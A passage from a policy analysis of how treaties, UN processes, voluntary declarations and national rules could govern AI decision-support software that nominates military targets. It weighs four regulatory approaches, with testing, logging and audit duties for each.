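Even a binding protocol would probably leave decision support alone, because the experts' working definition excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target.

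The experts could still affect such programs indirectly. If the final text said that people "determine" a target only if they have enough time and information, a state could no longer avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by having an officer approve a list of targets without reading it. But this would help only where the weapon might otherwise count as autonomous, such as a drone that receives its targets straight from a program, and not where a pilot drops the bomb.

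### The General Assembly's wider process

The newer process began with General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. The Assembly passes separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, and this one asked governments for their views with a focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. It covers a system's whole life, from pre-design work to withdrawal from service. Governments can therefore discuss a program that ranks buildings even if it has no connection to a weapon.

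A second resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to organisations as well as governments. Human Rights Watch devoted its briefing for the exchanges to AI that supports decisions on the use of force, and left out autonomous weapons because it wants a separate treaty on them.

The organisation asked for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states had ensured, among other things, that people understood the systems, that attacks came no faster than users could mentally handle, and that officers were not approving decisions that machines had in effect already made. This would almost reverse the exemption, because human approval would not be enough to make targeting software acceptable.

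Countries that are spending billions on the software are unlikely to accept a moratorium this broad. Its scope is also hard to define. A program that puts warehouse 14 at the top of a list is probably a basis for the decision to bomb it, but it is less clear whether a program that only translates an intercepted phone call is also a basis for that decision.

Human Rights Watch makes a narrower point that governments could accept without agreeing to a moratorium. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force that creates time pressure by choosing fast software should not be able to use that pressure as an excuse for checking less. This seems right when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. But if rockets are about to leave the warehouse and hit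 a city, the enemy has created much of the urgency, and a shorter check may be all that is feasible.

The General Assembly process has so far produced two resolutions, a collection of governments' views and the exchanges in June. It does not appear to have produced an agreed rule for decision support or a mandate to negotiate one. Resolutions need only a majority, so a few opponents cannot stop the discussion as they could under the weapons convention. But resolutions are recommendations, so they cannot force a military to test its software.

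Having two tracks could also make it easy to neglect decision support. A government that wants to appear active can point to the detailed talks on autonomous weapons while the General Assembly discusses everything else in general terms. But adding decision support to the weapons talks now would give reluctant states another reason to withhold consensus. Keeping the processes separate makes sense if the General Assembly moves from collecting views to addressing specific questions, such as what testing is needed for a program that nominates targets.

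### Voluntary promises on military AI

Governments have also made non-binding promises at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in 2023, produced a "Call to Action", and the second, in 2024, a "Blueprint for Action". Both deal with military AI in general, so they cover decision support as well as weapons. The blueprint also calls for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this passage applies to the information a leader receives as well as to the launch.

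Support for the summits has weakened. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in February 2026, signed its "Pathways to Action". Neither the United States nor China signed. The United States had supported both the 2023 call and the 2024 blueprint, while China had supported only the call.

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, on the last day of the first summit. The declaration treats software that generates recommendations as AI, even if it controls nothing physical. Countries that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including uses outside weapons, and that training should reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that relevant defence staff should be able to audit the methods and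 data behind a system. In the valley, these promises would require a senior official to oversee the program that ranked the buildings, and its users to know how it tends to fail.

The countries that have endorsed the declaration include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and all EU members, but not China or Russia. Nobody inspects whether the endorsing countries keep their promises, and the declaration contains no penalty for breaking them.

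Human Rights Watch objects that such texts use vague language about "responsibility", which can obscure duties states already have under the law of armed conflict. The objection is strongest when a government cites a voluntary promise as if it were the only rule. But voluntary texts can lead to firmer domestic rules. Australia wrote its 2026 policy partly to carry out its commitments under the first two REAIM texts and the Political Declaration, and its defence staff must now follow the policy.

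The table compares the main instruments. Of these, national policies set the clearest duties for decision support, but a government can change its policy on its own.

| Instrument | Coverage of decision support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **UK, JSP 936** | Express | Mandatory ministry policy, not a statute |
| **Australia, 2026 policy** | Covers all defence AI, but its instruction on weapon reviews mentions only AI in weapon systems | Mandatory department policy, not a statute |
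| **NATO principles** | General | Political commitment |
| **Instrument under the weapons convention** | Probably none | Undecided, with two more years of work |
| **General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58** | Open for discussion, with no specific duties | Not binding |
| **REAIM texts** | General, with a specific passage on nuclear decisions | Not binding |
| **Political Declaration** | Includes software that makes recommendations | Not binding |

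## Other places to draw the line

Britain and Australia have rules for military AI that apply whether a person or a machine fires the weapon, but neither has published a minimum standard for an officer's review or a maximum error rate for a targeting program. A state that wanted to replace or tighten the exemption has four main options. It could define what counts as a human decision, cover any AI that materially shapes a decision to use force, set stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm, or regulate the whole targeting process.

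Four systems are useful for comparing these rules:

- a **supply forecaster** that predicts how much fuel and ammunition a brigade will need next week;
- a **target-ranking tool**, like the program that scored the valley's four hundred buildings;
- a **drone that finishes an attack alone** after its operator has chosen the target, as earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do if they lost their data link, according to Tan;
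- a **close-defence gun**, such as the Phalanx, that shoots down incoming missiles automatically.

The forecaster needs little more than ordinary software testing. The ranking tool needs the most scrutiny, because it can propose many mistaken attacks in a day. The drone and the gun also need serious testing, but their tasks are much narrower.

### Define what a human decision is

A state could keep the existing line but not count a hurried click as a decision. Its rule might read: "A person has chosen a target only if that person was free to refuse and studied the evidence for and against attacking it, including some that did not come through the software that proposed the target. Otherwise, that software must meet the same standards as an autonomous weapon."

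The reasoning behind the second sentence comes from Blanchard and Bruun, who argue that operators who passively approve whatever a decision-support system recommends are in effect using it as an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch makes similar demands, but as conditions for lifting the moratorium it wants on AI targeting, so it would not accept this definition in place of a moratorium.

The definition would also have to limit how broadly a person can choose. Tan points out that the Pentagon does not specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators selected groups of targets at Russian airfields on their screens. Their drones could then adjust course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard cameras, and detonate by themselves. An operator who selects "aircraft at this airfield" leaves much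 more of the choice to the drone than one who selects "the four bombers beside this runway". A good definition would therefore limit the area, time and number of objects that a selection can cover.

The main drawback is the number of staff needed. Studying 1,000 nominations for ten minutes each would occupy 21 officers for an eight-hour shift, or 42 if two officers had to examine each target independently. War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. To check compliance, inspectors could read the logs of what officers opened, and testers could plant false targets to see whether officers reject them.

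Hepworth and colleagues would object that this kind of control micromanages machines that commanders should treat like trusted subordinates. But the Australian doctrine they draw on makes that trust depend on a subordinate's competence at the assigned task. A commander who wants to supervise a ranking tool less closely should have evidence of its competence, such as its error rate in comparable terrain. A state could allow shorter reviews for a tool with a good measured record.

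### Cover AI that shapes the decision

The second kind of rule would not depend on how carefully the officer reviewed the target. It might read: "Strict requirements apply to an AI system whenever its output, or the lack of a warning from it, is a main reason for attacking a person or object, whoever fires the weapon." The words about a missing warning would cover cases like Minab, where staff had relied on Maven to flag old intelligence.

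The House subcommittee's draft has a similar scope. The US homeland security department already applies a related test to its own work. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, privacy or safety. Its staff are not allowed to rely solely on AI to arrest or search people, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. The Pentagon's weapons directive has no matching rule for an officer who approves an air strike.

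A ban on using AI as the *sole* basis for an attack is easy to evade, because an analyst can glance at one blurred photograph and count it as a second source. A rule for any AI that *influences* an attack would cover far too much, requiring the same scrutiny for a weather forecast as for a target list. Hepworth and colleagues note that a system that only merges sensor data into a shared picture still influences a commander, but so does every other piece of information.

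"A main reason" is a workable middle standard. Staff could apply it by asking whether, without the program's output, the target would have reached the list or the officer would have approved it. The ranking tool would usually meet this test, but the weather forecast usually would not.

The homeland security directive also provides that using AI for translation or transcription does not count as relying solely on AI. An armed force should be careful about copying that exception. If the only evidence against warehouse 14 is an intercepted phone call, and a program translates "sacks of grain" as "rockets", the translation is a main reason for the attack.

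Much of the cost to a defence ministry would come from changing how it buys software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and delivery in small stages, but gave weak or no guidance on training data, tracing how a model was made, when to retrain it and what to do if its performance drifts. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but each project office has to work out how to apply them. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI track to the existing process, which would probably be cheaper than building a separate one.

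Auditors could check compliance by picking target files at random, removing each program's contribution and judging whether the remaining evidence still justifies the attack. Staff might reply that they weighed many sources and that no single output was a main reason. The rule could therefore treat any program cited in a target file as covered unless staff show otherwise.

Waivers are harder to prevent. MeriTalk reports that the homeland security department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's directive, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. A defence ministry that adopted a broad rule would face strong pressure to create the same power.

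### Grade the duties by possible harm

A third rule would cover every system but demand much more of some than others. A system would need more testing and approval from a more senior official if its mistakes could kill more people, if it could make them more often, or if people would have less time to stop them. Officials would have to rate the system as if nobody will catch its mistakes, unless they have measured how many of them people catch.

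Britain and Australia already grade military AI by risk, and Human Rights Watch argues that different military uses call for different policies. One weakness of the British approach is that it rates the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The last sentence of the clause would correct this.

Suppose a target-ranking tool nominates 200 targets a day, 10 percent of them are wrong, and each mistaken strike kills three civilians. With no review, 60 civilians would die each day. If tests show that officers catch 90 percent of the errors, six would die. If officers catch only 39 percent, because they mostly see the same information the program used, about 37 would die. An autonomous drone with the same error rate that attacks twice a day would kill 0.6 civilians a day on average. Officials who considered both the scale of use and the measured quality of the review would put the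 ranking tool in a higher class than the drone.

The rating would also have to reflect where and how people use the system. Blanchard and Bruun identify three sets of conditions that affect the risk:

- **Operating conditions:** how crowded, changeable and well understood the area is.
- **System affordances:** what the software, hardware and connections make possible.
- **Control architecture:** who can authorise the system's use, when, and with how much automation.

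In some experimental programmes, engineers have connected decision-support software to fire-control systems so that the software can cue a weapon automatically. Connecting the ranking tool this way would raise its rating even if its code stayed the same.

Any such scheme causes delay, which the Pentagon has recently tried to reduce for weapons that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo signed on 28 September directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials can grant temporary approval while staff complete the paperwork.

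Most of these ideas would suit a graded rule for AI. But the memo also spares systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. That makes sense for a microphone that listens for drones. Treating targeting software the same way would recreate the exemption for systems that do not fire the weapon.

Officials could also manipulate the ratings by choosing convenient assumptions. They might rate the ranking tool for 20 nominations a day, and a headquarters might then use it for 200. Such overuse is fairly easy to detect, because the software can count its own nominations. Approval could lapse automatically once the count passes the declared limit. Inspectors would have to add up the nominations from all the programs at a headquarters, or it could stay under the limit by dividing the work among several tools.

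### Regulate the whole targeting process

Under a fourth rule, a state would focus less on individual programs: "A headquarters may attack only targets that have come through a process it has tested from start to finish, with the staff, data, software and pace it will use in war. One named commander answers for the result."

Assaad and Dorsey come closest to proposing a rule for the whole targeting process. They would identify the legal obligations that apply to a system at the planning stage, design it so that people can explain and audit its outputs, test it during development, and train operators in both the technology and their legal duties. They would also require transparency and human control at each stage of targeting, from building the target list to assessing the strike. Their framework is for AI systems, whereas a rule for the whole process would also cover paper files and human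 analysts.

Minab is the best argument for the wider scope. The system that held the 2019 note about the school was not connected to the main targeting database, and the civilian-protection staff were gone. Testing Maven alone would not have fixed either problem, but a test of the whole process might have exposed both.

Testers could insert outdated records and false reports at the start of the process and count how many reach final approval as targets. If none of 29 false targets gets through, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten would, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a hundred would, they would need about 300 false targets with no failures. Both results hold only if the planted targets resemble the mistakes the headquarters will face in war.

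This would probably be the most expensive of the four rules. A full exercise occupies the whole headquarters, and a new model or a large staff cut could require another one.

The exercise could also create false confidence. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, and note that simulations cannot fully reproduce its changing conditions. A headquarters might do well in an exercise set in farmland and badly in a crowded city. A state could limit each approval to conditions like those in the test. The state would also learn a lot from failures, since a process that approves false targets in a calm exercise is unlikely to do better in combat.

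### What the rules would require in practice

All four rules could impose similar practical duties, but for different systems. The most basic duty is realistic testing. Testers of the ranking tool should include buildings that are easy to mistake for depots, such as grain stores at harvest time and schools that were once barracks. They should also record which regions and seasons they have not tested, so that commanders know the limits of the results. Human Rights Watch objects that armed forces have been using the battlefield as a testing ground, and argues that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard.

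Data should have expiry dates. A truck's position may be useless after ten minutes, while a runway's location may stay correct for years. Suppose a database lists 10,000 fixed sites and each record expires after 90 days. Analysts would have to recheck about 111 sites a day, which at half an hour each would take seven analysts working full time. Rechecking a site only when someone proposes to attack it would take less work, but that would be difficult if a war began with a thousand strikes in a day.

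The system should block any target nomination that relies on an expired record until somebody confirms the record. A warning alone may not be enough, since senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the Minab school. If a commander has to override the block in an emergency, the system should log the commander's name and reason.

Logs should show what the officer saw, including the evidence they opened, the program's score, its version and the date of the data. Such records should be practical for a program that proposes air strikes, since the Pentagon already requires similar ones when AI helps to write its software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction in force since 8 September, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. A person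 must also approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security.

Good logs help armed forces learn from mistakes as well as assign blame. War on the Rocks points out that after the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do the same for a system if nobody could trace how it reached its recommendation.

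A minimum review time is easy to enforce but crude, because an officer can look at a screen for ten minutes without learning anything. Setting the pace by experiment would be better. Testers could slow the flow of nominations until officers caught an agreed share of planted errors, and the headquarters could then adopt that pace as its limit.

The rules should also restrict approving targets in batches. An officer could approve several objects together if they form one recognisable unit, such as the launchers of an air-defence battery parked in one field, and the same evidence supports attacking all of them. Fifty scattered buildings would need fifty separate decisions. A commander could still approve an overall plan of attack, provided that somebody had checked each target in it.

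Incident reports should include bad nominations that officers rejected, as the Senate proposals would require, and should go to an office outside the command that planned the strike. That office, or another independent one, would also need the power to suspend a system whose measured error rate passed a set limit. Designated officials at the homeland security department have a milder power to require staff to retire AI uses that violate the department's directive.

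A commander might reasonably fear losing important software in the middle of a battle. The office could suspend only the use that had gone wrong, such as nominating buildings near homes as targets, and leave the program available for other work. Temporary approvals would help too, because they end on a known date unless new tests justify renewing them.

### How the rules treat the same four systems

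The table assumes that each rule works as written, without waivers. The existing line is the one in the 2023 US directive.

| Rule | Supply forecaster | Target-ranking tool | Drone that finishes an attack | Close-defence gun | Covers too much | Covers too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing line** | Outside | Outside | Lighter review | Usually excused from senior review | Very little | Ranking tool |
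| **Real human decision** | Outside | Strict rules only if the review is poor | Lighter review if the choice was real and narrow | Strict rules, unless it has an exception | Gun | Untested ranking tool with careful reviewers |
| **AI that shapes the decision** | Outside, unless staff use it to choose targets | Strict rules | Unclear, because the decision comes first | Strict rules | Gun and some minor intelligence tools | Drone |
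| **Duties graded by harm** | Minimal duties | Strictest duties | Depends on flight time and surroundings | Moderate duties | Little, if the ratings are honest | Any system that officials underrate |
| **Whole process** | Outside | Tested with its staff | Tested with its crew | Poor fit, because it has no target list | Staff work that involves no AI | Gun |

A rule about influence should supplement the rules for weapons instead of replacing them, as the drone example shows. The drone's operator may have chosen the truck without any help from AI. If the tracking software then follows the wrong truck out from under a bridge, the error occurs after the decision, and a rule about what shaped the decision may not cover it.

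The supply forecaster looks harmless in every row, but its use could change. If intelligence staff gave it data on the enemy's fuel and used its forecasts to choose which depots to bomb, the second and third rules would impose stricter duties on it, while the existing line would still exempt it.

Grading by harm fits the four systems best, although it relies heavily on honest ratings. A state could reduce that weakness by combining the rules. It could apply strict duties to any AI that is a main reason for an attack, grade those duties by possible harm, and require a real human decision. It would keep its existing rules for autonomous weapons, and could test how well the combination works in exercises that cover the whole process.

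### Where states could negotiate

A state could adopt any of these rules alone, but allies share targeting software, and rivals may worry about restraining only themselves. Blanchard and Bruun set out three diplomatic options for addressing decision-support systems.

States could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent more than a decade on human control and the risks to civilians, and could build on that work. But the talks cover weapons whether or not they use AI, so diplomats could neglect problems specific to AI and the lessons of regulating it in fields such as health care and policing. There are also so many kinds of decision-support system that the diplomats would have to either limit themselves to the few that most resemble weapons or cover them all superficially.

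This option is less attractive after the November conference, because countries that cannot yet agree to negotiate on autonomous weapons are unlikely to agree quickly on target lists. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, but the attempt failed, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

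The second option is a new process dedicated to decision-support systems. States could create it within the General Assembly's work on military AI or the REAIM summits, or as a separate working group under the weapons talks. It could consider human rights and data collection as well as the law of armed conflict. It would need money and expertise, and agreeing on its scope would probably take years. Because decision-support systems overlap with weapon systems, separate processes might produce conflicting rules. A program that assigns targets to forty drones could count as part of a weapon in one forum and as decision support in the other, and its owner would prefer the looser rule.

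A modest version of this may be taking shape. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. The forum belongs to a new centre that has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The institute is also preparing voluntary guidelines for responsible conduct by industry. Its director was vague about what the forum would do.

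A third option is for states to take no specific approach to decision support and hope that general agreements on military AI will cover it. This is flexible and avoids arguments over definitions, but Blanchard and Bruun expect those agreements to be too general to address its particular risks. The next REAIM summit, planned for Nairobi in April 2027, will be a chance to see whether they are right.

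Blanchard and Bruun do not choose among the three. They think the facts could justify any of them and that the choice will depend on governments' willingness to act, which varies. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, Pakistan warned that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets, while the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". The American objection concerned far more advanced systems than the one that ranked the valley's buildings, so it does not necessarily rule out talks on target lists.

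The four rules also suit different forums. The weapons talks could define what counts as a real human decision, because their draft already depends on whether people determined the target. Rules based on influence or possible harm would need a forum with a wider scope. Testing a whole headquarters is mostly a national matter, since few states would let foreigners watch. But states could develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after attacks, as Human Rights Watch proposes, without letting foreigners watch their tests. They could begin by agreeing on how to test a reviewer with planted errors, which would reveal nothing about anyone's real targets.
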